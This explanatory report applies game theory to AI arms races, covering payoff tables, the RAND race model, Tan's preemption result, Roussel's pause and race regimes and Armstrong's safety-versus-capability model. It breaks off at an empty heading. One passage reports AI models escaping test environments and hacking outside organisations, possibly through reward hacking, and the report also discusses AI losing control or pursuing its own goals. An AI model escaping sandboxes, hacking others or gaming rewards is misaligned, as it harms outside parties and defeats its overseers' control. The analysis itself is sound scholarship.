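# Could openly deployed AI overpower human decision-makers? What game theory says about strategic competition

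## What the question means and the game theory it needs

In strategic competition, such as arms races, price wars, treaty talks and military crises, each side's best move depends on what the others do. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a Harvard Kennedy School study group, describes how states have begun to bring AI into such contests by building it into their armed forces, diplomacy and decision-making. This report asks whether these systems, once in use, could leave human decision-makers unable to protect their interests. A rival with a better system might cause this, and so might the systems themselves. Most attempts to answer the question rely on game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, which security scholars applied to arms races and nuclear deterrence long before they applied it to AI.

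As of December 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) can finish some jobs that take a skilled person days. The evaluation group METR rates models by their "50% time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time a human takes to complete software tasks that a model solves with 50% probability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the best figure in March at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November it was about a working week and doubling every 3.6 months. Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. In Hong's test of six models on the everyday tasks of the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2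 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Agents also still often need human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. These findings cover only models whose abilities outsiders can test or whose makers choose to describe them. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to sources quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

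### What "in the open" can mean

Open deployment means using an AI system in the world, where it affects others. Mishra and colleagues recount, for example, that Ukraine's forces used MetaConstellation, a data tool from the American company Palantir, to find targets for long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson. The software mattered to Russian troops because of what it let Ukraine do, even though they could not copy it or look inside it.

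An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. This matters here because it affects who gets the capability. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a rival army, or a militia with enough computers, could use the same model without permission.

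A system can also be open in the sense that rivals can see how advanced it is or how it will act. This changes behaviour even before anyone uses the system. In an early model of the race to build AI, Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely, because competitors then skimp on safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) discusses this result. Visibility can also help the owner, since a machine built to retaliate deters only those who know about it.

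A system may be open in one of these ways and closed in the others. A laboratory can keep a model's weights secret and not sell the model to anyone, yet still use it every day on work that affects outsiders. An Anthropic spokesperson made a related point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### What it means to be overpowered

Overpowering human decision-makers means leaving them unable to protect their interests. The most obvious means is force. If a swarm of coordinated drones overwhelms a country's air defences, the people who relied on those defences have lost, whatever they decide afterwards.

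Most disputes never lead to war. Suppose two governments both claim an island, and one acquires such a swarm. The other may give up the island in negotiations because it expects to lose a war. The treaty looks ordinary, but the weaker government has accepted terms it would have refused a year earlier. This is harder to detect than a military defeat, because one has to know what the terms would have been without the AI.

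People can also drop out of the decision altogether. Military writers distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each action, from one "on the loop", who watches and can interrupt, and one outside it, who can do neither in time. A commander outside the loop no longer decides, even if the machine wins the battle for them. An organisation can bring this about without any enemy, through a series of steps that each look sensible, and it may be pleased with the results for years.

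It also matters who does the overpowering. A state or firm might use AI as an instrument against other people, in which case some humans lose and others gain. Or an AI system might pursue its own goals, in which case its owner may be among the losers. Roussel and colleagues include this difference in their model of a race between two states towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Losing the race hurts only the loser, but losing control of the system hurts both states, so they treat it as a "public cost". Their model treats the AI as a risk that the two states take, not as a player.

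Events have made the second case less hypothetical. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models also broke out of a test environment and hacked outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. These break-ins show systems acting outside the limits their owners had set, but they are weaker evidence that the systems have lasting aims. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and a model that has learned to cheat for a higher score may break through a barrier with no aim beyond that score.

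### Three games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Payoffs are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player, with higher numbers better. A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a player best whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who favour different coffee shops but care more about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, since a friend who left would end up alone, and the theory provides no way to choose between the two.

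In the **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. Here it is as a race between two states, A and B, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy for A, and by symmetry for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2. Both would prefer to hold back and get 3 each, but neither can bring that about alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, puts a defence minister in this position. A strict, verifiable limit on autonomous weapons would preserve rough parity with the rival, while acceleration on both sides would spend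 resources on a dangerous arms race.

The **coordination game** that matters most here, often called the stag hunt, comes from swapping two of those payoffs. Mutual restraint is now worth 4, and racing alone is worth 3:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is no longer dominant. If A expects B to hold back, A does best by holding back too. There are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one occurs depends on how much the states trust each other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A's expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is at least as good when *p* is at least one half. If betrayal is worse, so that a state that holds back alone gets −3 instead of 1, the equilibria stay the same, but A needs to be five-sixths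 sure of B before restraint is as good as racing. Two states can then agree that mutual restraint is the best outcome and still race because each is only 70% sure that the other will hold back.

In the **game of chicken**, each side wants the other to yield, and the worst outcome comes if neither does:

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A stands firm** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

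In the two stable outcomes, one side stands firm and the other gives way. Each side wants to be the firm one, but if both stand firm, both get 1. Crises between nuclear powers have this structure, which is why *GT-HarmBench* pairs chicken with brinkmanship. It pairs the prisoner's dilemma with races for capability.

### Commitment and bargaining power

In Chicken, a player can gain an advantage by having fewer options. Suppose A makes it impossible for itself to yield, and B learns of this before choosing. B now gets 2 by yielding or 1 by not yielding, so B yields and A gets 4. The textbook example is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the oncoming car. This is called commitment, which means giving up later freedom of choice so that others believe a threat or promise. It works only if the other side finds out in time and believes it. If both drivers throw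 out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Commitment can also support restraint. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if A binds itself to copy B's choice, B gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing, so B holds back. This requires that A can reliably observe B's choice and that B trusts the mechanism that binds A, conditions that rival states seldom meet.

A threat may become believable without any commitment if carrying it out becomes less harmful to the side making it. Mishra and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons have this effect because a state can use them at low cost and without a large mobilisation. In the chicken table, this would raise A's payoff from a clash, say from 1 to 2.5. Standing firm is then dominant for A, and B, who still gets 1 from a clash, does best to yield. Mishra and colleagues also warn that these weapons create new ways for a conflict to escalate unintentionally,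 a risk the altered table leaves out.

Bargaining power is the share of what is at stake that a side can secure, given what it gets if talks fail. Take a publisher and a translation agency that can earn 100 together from a book. If they fail to agree, each can earn 20 elsewhere. Agreement therefore creates an extra 60, and a common rule of thumb divides the extra equally:

share of A = A's fallback + ½ × (total − A's fallback − B's fallback)

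Each side gets 20 + 30 = 50. Now the publisher buys a translation system that would let it earn 50 without the agency. The extra from agreement shrinks to 30, so the publisher gets 50 + 15 = 65 and the agency's share drops to 35. The terms change even if the agency's work is as good as before and the publisher never switches the system on.

The publisher can also gain by making the agency's fallback worse. If the publisher's fallback stays at 20 but it cuts the agency's from 20 to nothing, the extra is 80 and the publisher gets 60. Military threats work the same way, improving the threatener's terms by making failure worse for the other side.

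Equal division is only a convention, and a patient or skilful negotiator may do better than half. The fallbacks set firmer limits. With fallbacks of 50 and 20, both sides gain from any deal that gives the publisher between 50 and 80. If the two fallbacks add up to more than 100, no deal can benefit both sides, and the talks fail however well anyone negotiates. Between states, the bargaining range is the set of settlements that both prefer to fighting. AI could shift that range or help one side get a better settlement within it, and each claim needs its own evidence.

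### What a model can establish

The results above follow from the numbers in the tables, but whether those numbers describe the United States and China is an empirical question. The first two tables differ only in whether racing alone beats mutual restraint, and a large part of the dispute over AI races concerns that comparison. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then rejects it, arguing that racing increases several risks and makes opponents more likely to race as well. It presents its payoffs mainly as a ranking and puts little weight on the exact numbers. A ranking is enough to find a dominant strategy, but working out how much trust restraint requires, or who gets what in a negotiation, also requires the sizes of the payoffs.

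Some assumptions are more basic than the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues allow each state two policies, to pause completely or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They take the 15% from expert surveys and note "significant model uncertainty". They also point out that states act on the losses they perceive. A correct estimate of the danger will not change the race if no head of government believes it.

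The length of the game also matters. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces a race designed by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe round adds 1 to a company's progress and an unsafe one adds 1.5. Within any single round, unsafe development is dominant, meaning that it has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. Over the expected nine rounds, a company that always chooses it makes 13.5 units of progress, compared with 9 for a company that always chooses safe development. But unsafe choices also add to a risk that the company loses everything at the end, including the prize, and an analysis of one round alone would miss this.

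Finally, the players may not behave as the theory assumes. In the autonomous-weapons scenario from *GT-HarmBench*, accelerating is the dominant strategy, so two self-interested advisers should give the same advice. But the language model Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating, while Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the limit.

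## When two rivals speed up and when they hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. The model uses four quantities, which people can debate separately, to work out whether a country does better by racing while its rival holds back than it would if both held back.

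### The RAND model

Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a cautious pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives *A*, while the other adopts the technology later and receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If at least one accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives. This loss represents the dangers of haste, such as losing control of the system, its misuse to make weapons, or a war between great powers.

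If *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, two cautious countries each expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − *c*, or 76 − *c*, while its cautious rival expects 44 − *c*. If both accelerate, the odds are even again and each expects 60 − *c*.

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for the accelerator, 34 for the other | 56 for the accelerator, 24 for the other |
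| Both accelerate | 50 each | 40 each |

With a cost of 10, accelerating yields 66 rather than 60 against a cautious rival, and 50 rather than 34 against an accelerating one. Both countries therefore accelerate, and each ends up 10 worse off than under mutual caution, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 20, accelerating against a cautious rival yields 56, less than the 60 from staying cautious, so mutual caution becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration remains one too, because against an accelerating rival, accelerating yields 40 and caution yields 24.

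The general condition follows from what a lone accelerator gains. Its chance of coming first rises by 0.5 − *x*, and coming first rather than second is worth *A* − *B*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game if the left side is smaller than *c*. Here the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If a treaty shared the benefits of AGI so that second place was worth 60, it would fall to 8, and a cost of 10 would then be enough to make restraint stable.

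Even when restraint is stable, it can be unlikely. At a cost of 20, a country gains 4 by being cautious if its rival is cautious too, but loses 16 if the rival accelerates. Caution is then worthwhile only if the rival is at least 80% likely to be cautious. At a cost of *c*, the required probability is 16/*c*, or 50% at a cost of 32 and 10% at 160.

Caution is never the best reply to a rival that is accelerating, however large *c* is. The rival's choice has already triggered the full cost, so holding back does not reduce it and only lowers the odds of winning.

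### When the rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory of the race on this point and directs it against the RAND model. Two developers compete for a prize worth *V*. The system is safe with probability π, the loser receives a share *S* of the prize, deployment costs *I*, and a disaster costs each side *D*. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) restates the payoffs compactly:

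first to deploy: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Going first is better once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), whatever the size of *D*.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system is 80% likely to be safe, the loser gets a tenth of the prize and a disaster costs each side 100. Going first beats going second once the prize is worth about 16, but deployment has a positive expected value only once the prize is worth about 42. Between those figures, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", a rational racer deploys at an expected loss. Raising the cost of a disaster to 200 moves the upper figure to 69 but leaves the lower one unchanged, so it reduces the expected value of racing without slowing the race.

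The argument compares going first with going second, never with a world in which nobody deploys. Tan acknowledges this, describing the opponent's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". So the result is compatible with the RAND model, where *c* also drops out once the rival accelerates. The disagreement is over whether one side's conduct can change whether its rival races. Tan's remedies work even if it can't. One is to share the prize, and in this example the region closes when the loser's share reaches 40%. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism* proposes that pairs of competitors strike such deals and check each other's compliance without an outside arbiter.

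The cancellation also requires a disaster to be equally likely whichever state wins the race. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption, and in their model a state can have reason to pause even while its rival races.

### Four worlds

In their race to superintelligence, the 15% risk of losing control arises only if the winner raced. A pausing state might still win, so its pause makes everyone safer even if the rival races on. Four quantities determine what each state does:

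- the capability gap between the states;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (second place is as good as first) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of losing control, in multiples of the value of a safe win;
- technological uncertainty, which governs how reliably the more capable state wins.

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale), Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for the harm from losing control, relative to the value of a safe win. Below about 1.6 times that value, both states race, which they call Preemption. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a coordination game called Trust, where neither wants to break a mutual pause. Above about 8.9 times, in Safe Harmony, each does best to pause whatever the other does. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from about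 1.6 to about 0.8, much as a smaller *A* − *B* does in the RAND model.

The remaining world, Subversion, arises only when the states are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both followed the same policy. For costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses to avoid catastrophe, even though its chance of winning falls to 62%. The laggard races because the leader's pause raises its own chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

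How much of this depends on the 15%? In the surveys behind that figure, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. Those answers concern advanced AI in general. They do not measure how much danger racing adds to a pause, yet the model attributes all of the risk to racing. The same number also determines how much faster a racer goes, because Roussel and colleagues treat safety as a tax on speed. Putting other values into their formulas, again for equal states, gives:

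| Risk if the winner raced | Cost above which a mutual pause is stable | Cost above which pausing is best even against a racer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A higher risk makes an agreed pause easier to keep. It also makes a lone pause harder to justify, because the more reckless racer is faster. But recklessness may not always increase speed. Abraham and colleagues note that hasty development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls it. The case for an agreed pause therefore seems to hold fairly well across these values, while the case for pausing alone depends heavily on how much faster recklessness makes a racer.

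Roussel and colleagues let states choose only between pausing and racing, on the ground that governments do decide in such blunt terms. But when both states in their model pause, one still wins, with the same odds as in a mutual race. A mutual pause therefore resembles a slow, careful race more than a ban, under which nobody would win. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third policy, to continue with more attention to safety. Other options lie outside the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States build resilience and the means to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. In the terms of these models, resilience reduces the harm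 from losing the race.

### Repeated choices and detection

Governments and firms can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, in which case both countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress and play another round.

If each country must stick to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when its interim return exceeds the return from accelerating alone by more than

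((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*)

With a cost of 10 and *p* = 0.9, this comes to 6/9, or about 0.67 per round, because the lone accelerator's advantage of 6 is spread over the nine rounds the countries can expect before AGI. Until then, a cautious AI industry would have to be more profitable than an accelerating one, which is far from obvious.

The threat of retaliation is a better way to keep both countries cautious. Under a "grim trigger", both stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. With no interim returns and the cost still at 10, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. A country that accelerates first has a 10% chance that AGI arrives at once, worth 66 to it, and a 90% chance of a mutual race worth 50. Its expected payoff is 51.6, less than the 60 from staying cautious. The threat is also believable, since accelerating is the best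 reply to a rival that accelerates.

This calculation assumes that the rival notices cheating after one round. If the cheating stays hidden for nine rounds, the cheating country can expect 59.8, slightly too little to make cheating worthwhile. At ten rounds it can expect 60.4, which is enough. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that punishment works only if countries can detect a breach. Countries also have less reason to hold back as AGI gets closer. Even if cheating is detected after one round, it is worthwhile once the chance that AGI arrives in the current round exceeds 62.5%. If the countries knew for certain which round was the last, both would accelerate in it, because neither could be punished afterward. Expecting this, they would also accelerate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

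Something similar happens in populations of competing strategies. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that the most common strategy in Domingos and Han's repeated race changes with the maximum risk that unsafe choices bring. When that risk is 10%, the most common strategy is to always choose unsafely. At 60%, it is to start with an unsafe choice and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, it is to start with a safe choice and then copy the opponent.

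Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the top speed of capability growth. Whenever the most capable AI is ahead of what safety research supports, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. In one example, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety research advances at half the top speed of capability growth. If the effective disaster rate is below 0.5, permanent pacing (staying level with safety) is not an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not, because a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

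Below 0.5, the firms face no dilemma because each earns more when both race than when both pace. These earnings leave out the harm a disaster does to everyone else. In the middle range, both prefer mutual pacing to a mutual race, and the prospect of that race is enough to keep them pacing if each can see what the other is doing. Secrecy brings back the prisoner's dilemma. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, a firm that breaks from pacing can build a lead before the other responds. Pacing in this range then holds only if that delay is short enough. The gap between the leading laboratories' internal and public models creates this kind of delay, so a pause agreement would have to cover unreleased models.

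### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

A government that trusts its rival would keep a pause it could secretly break only if the two were in a coordination game. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is such a game, which it calls a trust dilemma. It starts from a premise held by advocates of racing, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a superpower would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it, and the few people in charge of the system could override democratic checks at home. In RAND's notation, *A* − *B* and *c* rise together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an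 AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

Whether that produces a trust dilemma depends on which rises faster. With *x* = 0.3, the shared cost must exceed a fifth of the first-mover advantage. Katzke and Futerman give reasons to think that cost is very large but no way to measure it. Their illustrative payoffs favor restraint: 10 each for cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do so. The RAND example with a cost of 20 is also a trust problem, but its threshold is 80%. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that verification could be far from perfect and still work follows from their own payoffs but not from RAND's. The danger to democracy also falls on citizens, and the leaders who would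 hold the new power may not count it as a cost.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state's decision to race depends on what it expects its rival to do. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the choice without making the technology any safer. Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement would be easier to verify than arms control for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that other states could observe. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with far less computing power.

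In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring domination. A small lead may not be enough, and a large one is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model's weights or train their own systems on its outputs. A runaway acceleration of AI research could open a large lead, but it would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI, and if that happened, no state would hold the advantage.

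They express the argument by adjusting a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. The risks of racing reduce the payoff from a mutual race to 1, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Doubts about domination then reduce the payoff from racing alone to 3. Racing now ties with restraint if the rival holds back, but still yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. On those payoffs, a state with any doubt about its rival should race, so the case for restraint relies on their further claim that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Deducting the shared risk from the lone racer's payoff as well, as Abraham and colleagues do, would make the table more favourable to restraint.

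In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) argues that institutions can change the type of game rivals play. Without intervention, AGI development "may become a prisoner's dilemma". Young proposes a consortium whose members register large training runs in advance and share their models' weights, with automatic penalties within 72 hours of a verified breach. Young argues that cooperation then lasts if members value the future enough and the pool of shared knowledge is worth more than a private lead. A weakness of the proof sketch is that it relies on a theorem for players who observe each other perfectly, although Young assumes audits that catch a cheat only 80% of the time.

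Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeating the game makes matters worse in this model, in contrast to the grim-trigger result. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, which again raises *c*. Sarah Kreps disputes the premise that speed is dangerous, arguing in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. If she is right, *c* is smaller than advocates of a pause believe, and the case for restraint is weaker.

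### What leaders believe

Leaders must act on their own estimates of *c* and *A* − *B*, and a disagreement over those estimates can be enough to start a race. Suppose one government puts the shared cost at 20 and the other puts it at 10. The government with the lower estimate accelerates whatever its rival does. The other, if it understands this, accelerates too, because it gets 40 by accelerating and 24 by holding back.

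Roussel and colleagues collect evidence that the perceived danger is growing. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans agreed that AI poses risks to humanity. This evidence concerns the danger of losing control, but it doesn't cover the value leaders place on winning, which may have risen at the same time. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. Roussel and colleagues judge that there currently looks to be limited room for a moratorium.

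Evidence about China is more limited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the view that China was racing to AGI. Abraham and colleagues suggest that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, American planners who assume China is racing could provoke it into doing so.

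Some leaders see both a large prize and a large danger in AI. In a 19,000-word essay reported by the news site Semafor, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing progress in AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

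Such statements are consistent with a trust dilemma, but they are weak evidence for one because a firm that intended to race would also want its rivals to slow down. In the RAND example, a country that accelerates gains 16 when its rival holds back, whether the shared loss is 10 or 20. Agreeing to inspections of unreleased models would be stronger evidence, since a firm that planned to cheat would have something to lose from them.

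## How leads, the number of competitors and open release change the race

The RAND model begins with two equal countries. In real races, one side may be months ahead, there may be many competitors, and some of them may release their AI models openly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how a lead and the number of competitors affect safety, which later researchers have extended.

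### Capability against caution

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8 and whose AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

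A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If *µ* is 10, dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a score that can reach 10. If *µ* is 0.5, recklessness can outweigh any difference in skill.

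What the teams know determines how careful they are. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

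*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams are more careful because they expect to win even if they go more slowly. Weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

When every team's capability is public, the safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken depends on the size of its lead, *Δ*, and the enmity between teams, *e*. If the leader sets its safety at *s*, the second team must set its own at least *Δ* lower to overtake. Winning is then worth at most *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader is therefore secure only if *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, the same lead allows a safety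 level of 0.6.

With enmity at 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

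When teams know each other's capabilities, a close race makes even very capable teams reckless. With two teams, doubling *µ* from 2 to 4 cuts the risk only by about half, since two strong teams can still be closely matched. If capabilities are private, the same change cuts the risk to a quarter, because the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak.

Making capabilities public can lower the risk, even in this model. With two teams and both enmity and *µ* at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private. Lower enmity reduces the risk in both cases. For two teams with *µ* at 2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42% to 23% when capabilities are public and from 33% to 19% when they are private.

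### When information about rivals helps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their race between two states, a quantity *m*, which they call decisiveness, governs how reliably better performance leads to victory. If *k* is capability minus safety, state 1 wins with probability

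1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. A higher *m* makes the race more decisive, so a state gains more by cutting corners. For two states that know they are equal, with enmity at 0.9, the equations imply a disaster risk of 26% when *m* is 3, 63% when it is 6 and 89% when it is 20.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. When information is public, some states learn that they are far apart and compete less, while others learn that they are close and cut corners. As luck becomes more important, closely matched states quickly become more careful, because a small gain in speed no longer wins the race. When information is private, much of the danger comes from weak states, which respond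 more slowly to the growing role of luck.

It is unclear whether AI development is decisive in this sense. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with technologies that improve on existing ones, and low decisiveness with a search for an idea that may not work. Publishing how far along each competitor is would be more dangerous if AI progress comes reliably from larger training runs than if it depends on an undiscovered method.

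Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example of each effect. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to discourage the United States. The Americans could not see the true numbers and believed they were far behind, so they built faster. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Sputnik launch of October 1957, by contrast, was public proof of a close race, and it prompted the United States to speed up a delayed satellite programme. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases cannot show how often either effect occurs.

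Hostility also affects whether a lagging state uses a risky technology while it is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of races for such technology, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader.

These results appear to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which secrecy makes it harder to keep a slow pace. The results differ because firms in that model can respond when they learn that a rival has broken a mutual slowdown. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so learning about a rival only tells them how close the race is. A pause agreement would therefore work best with inspections that reveal whether a laboratory has kept to the limits but little about who is ahead.

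### More competitors

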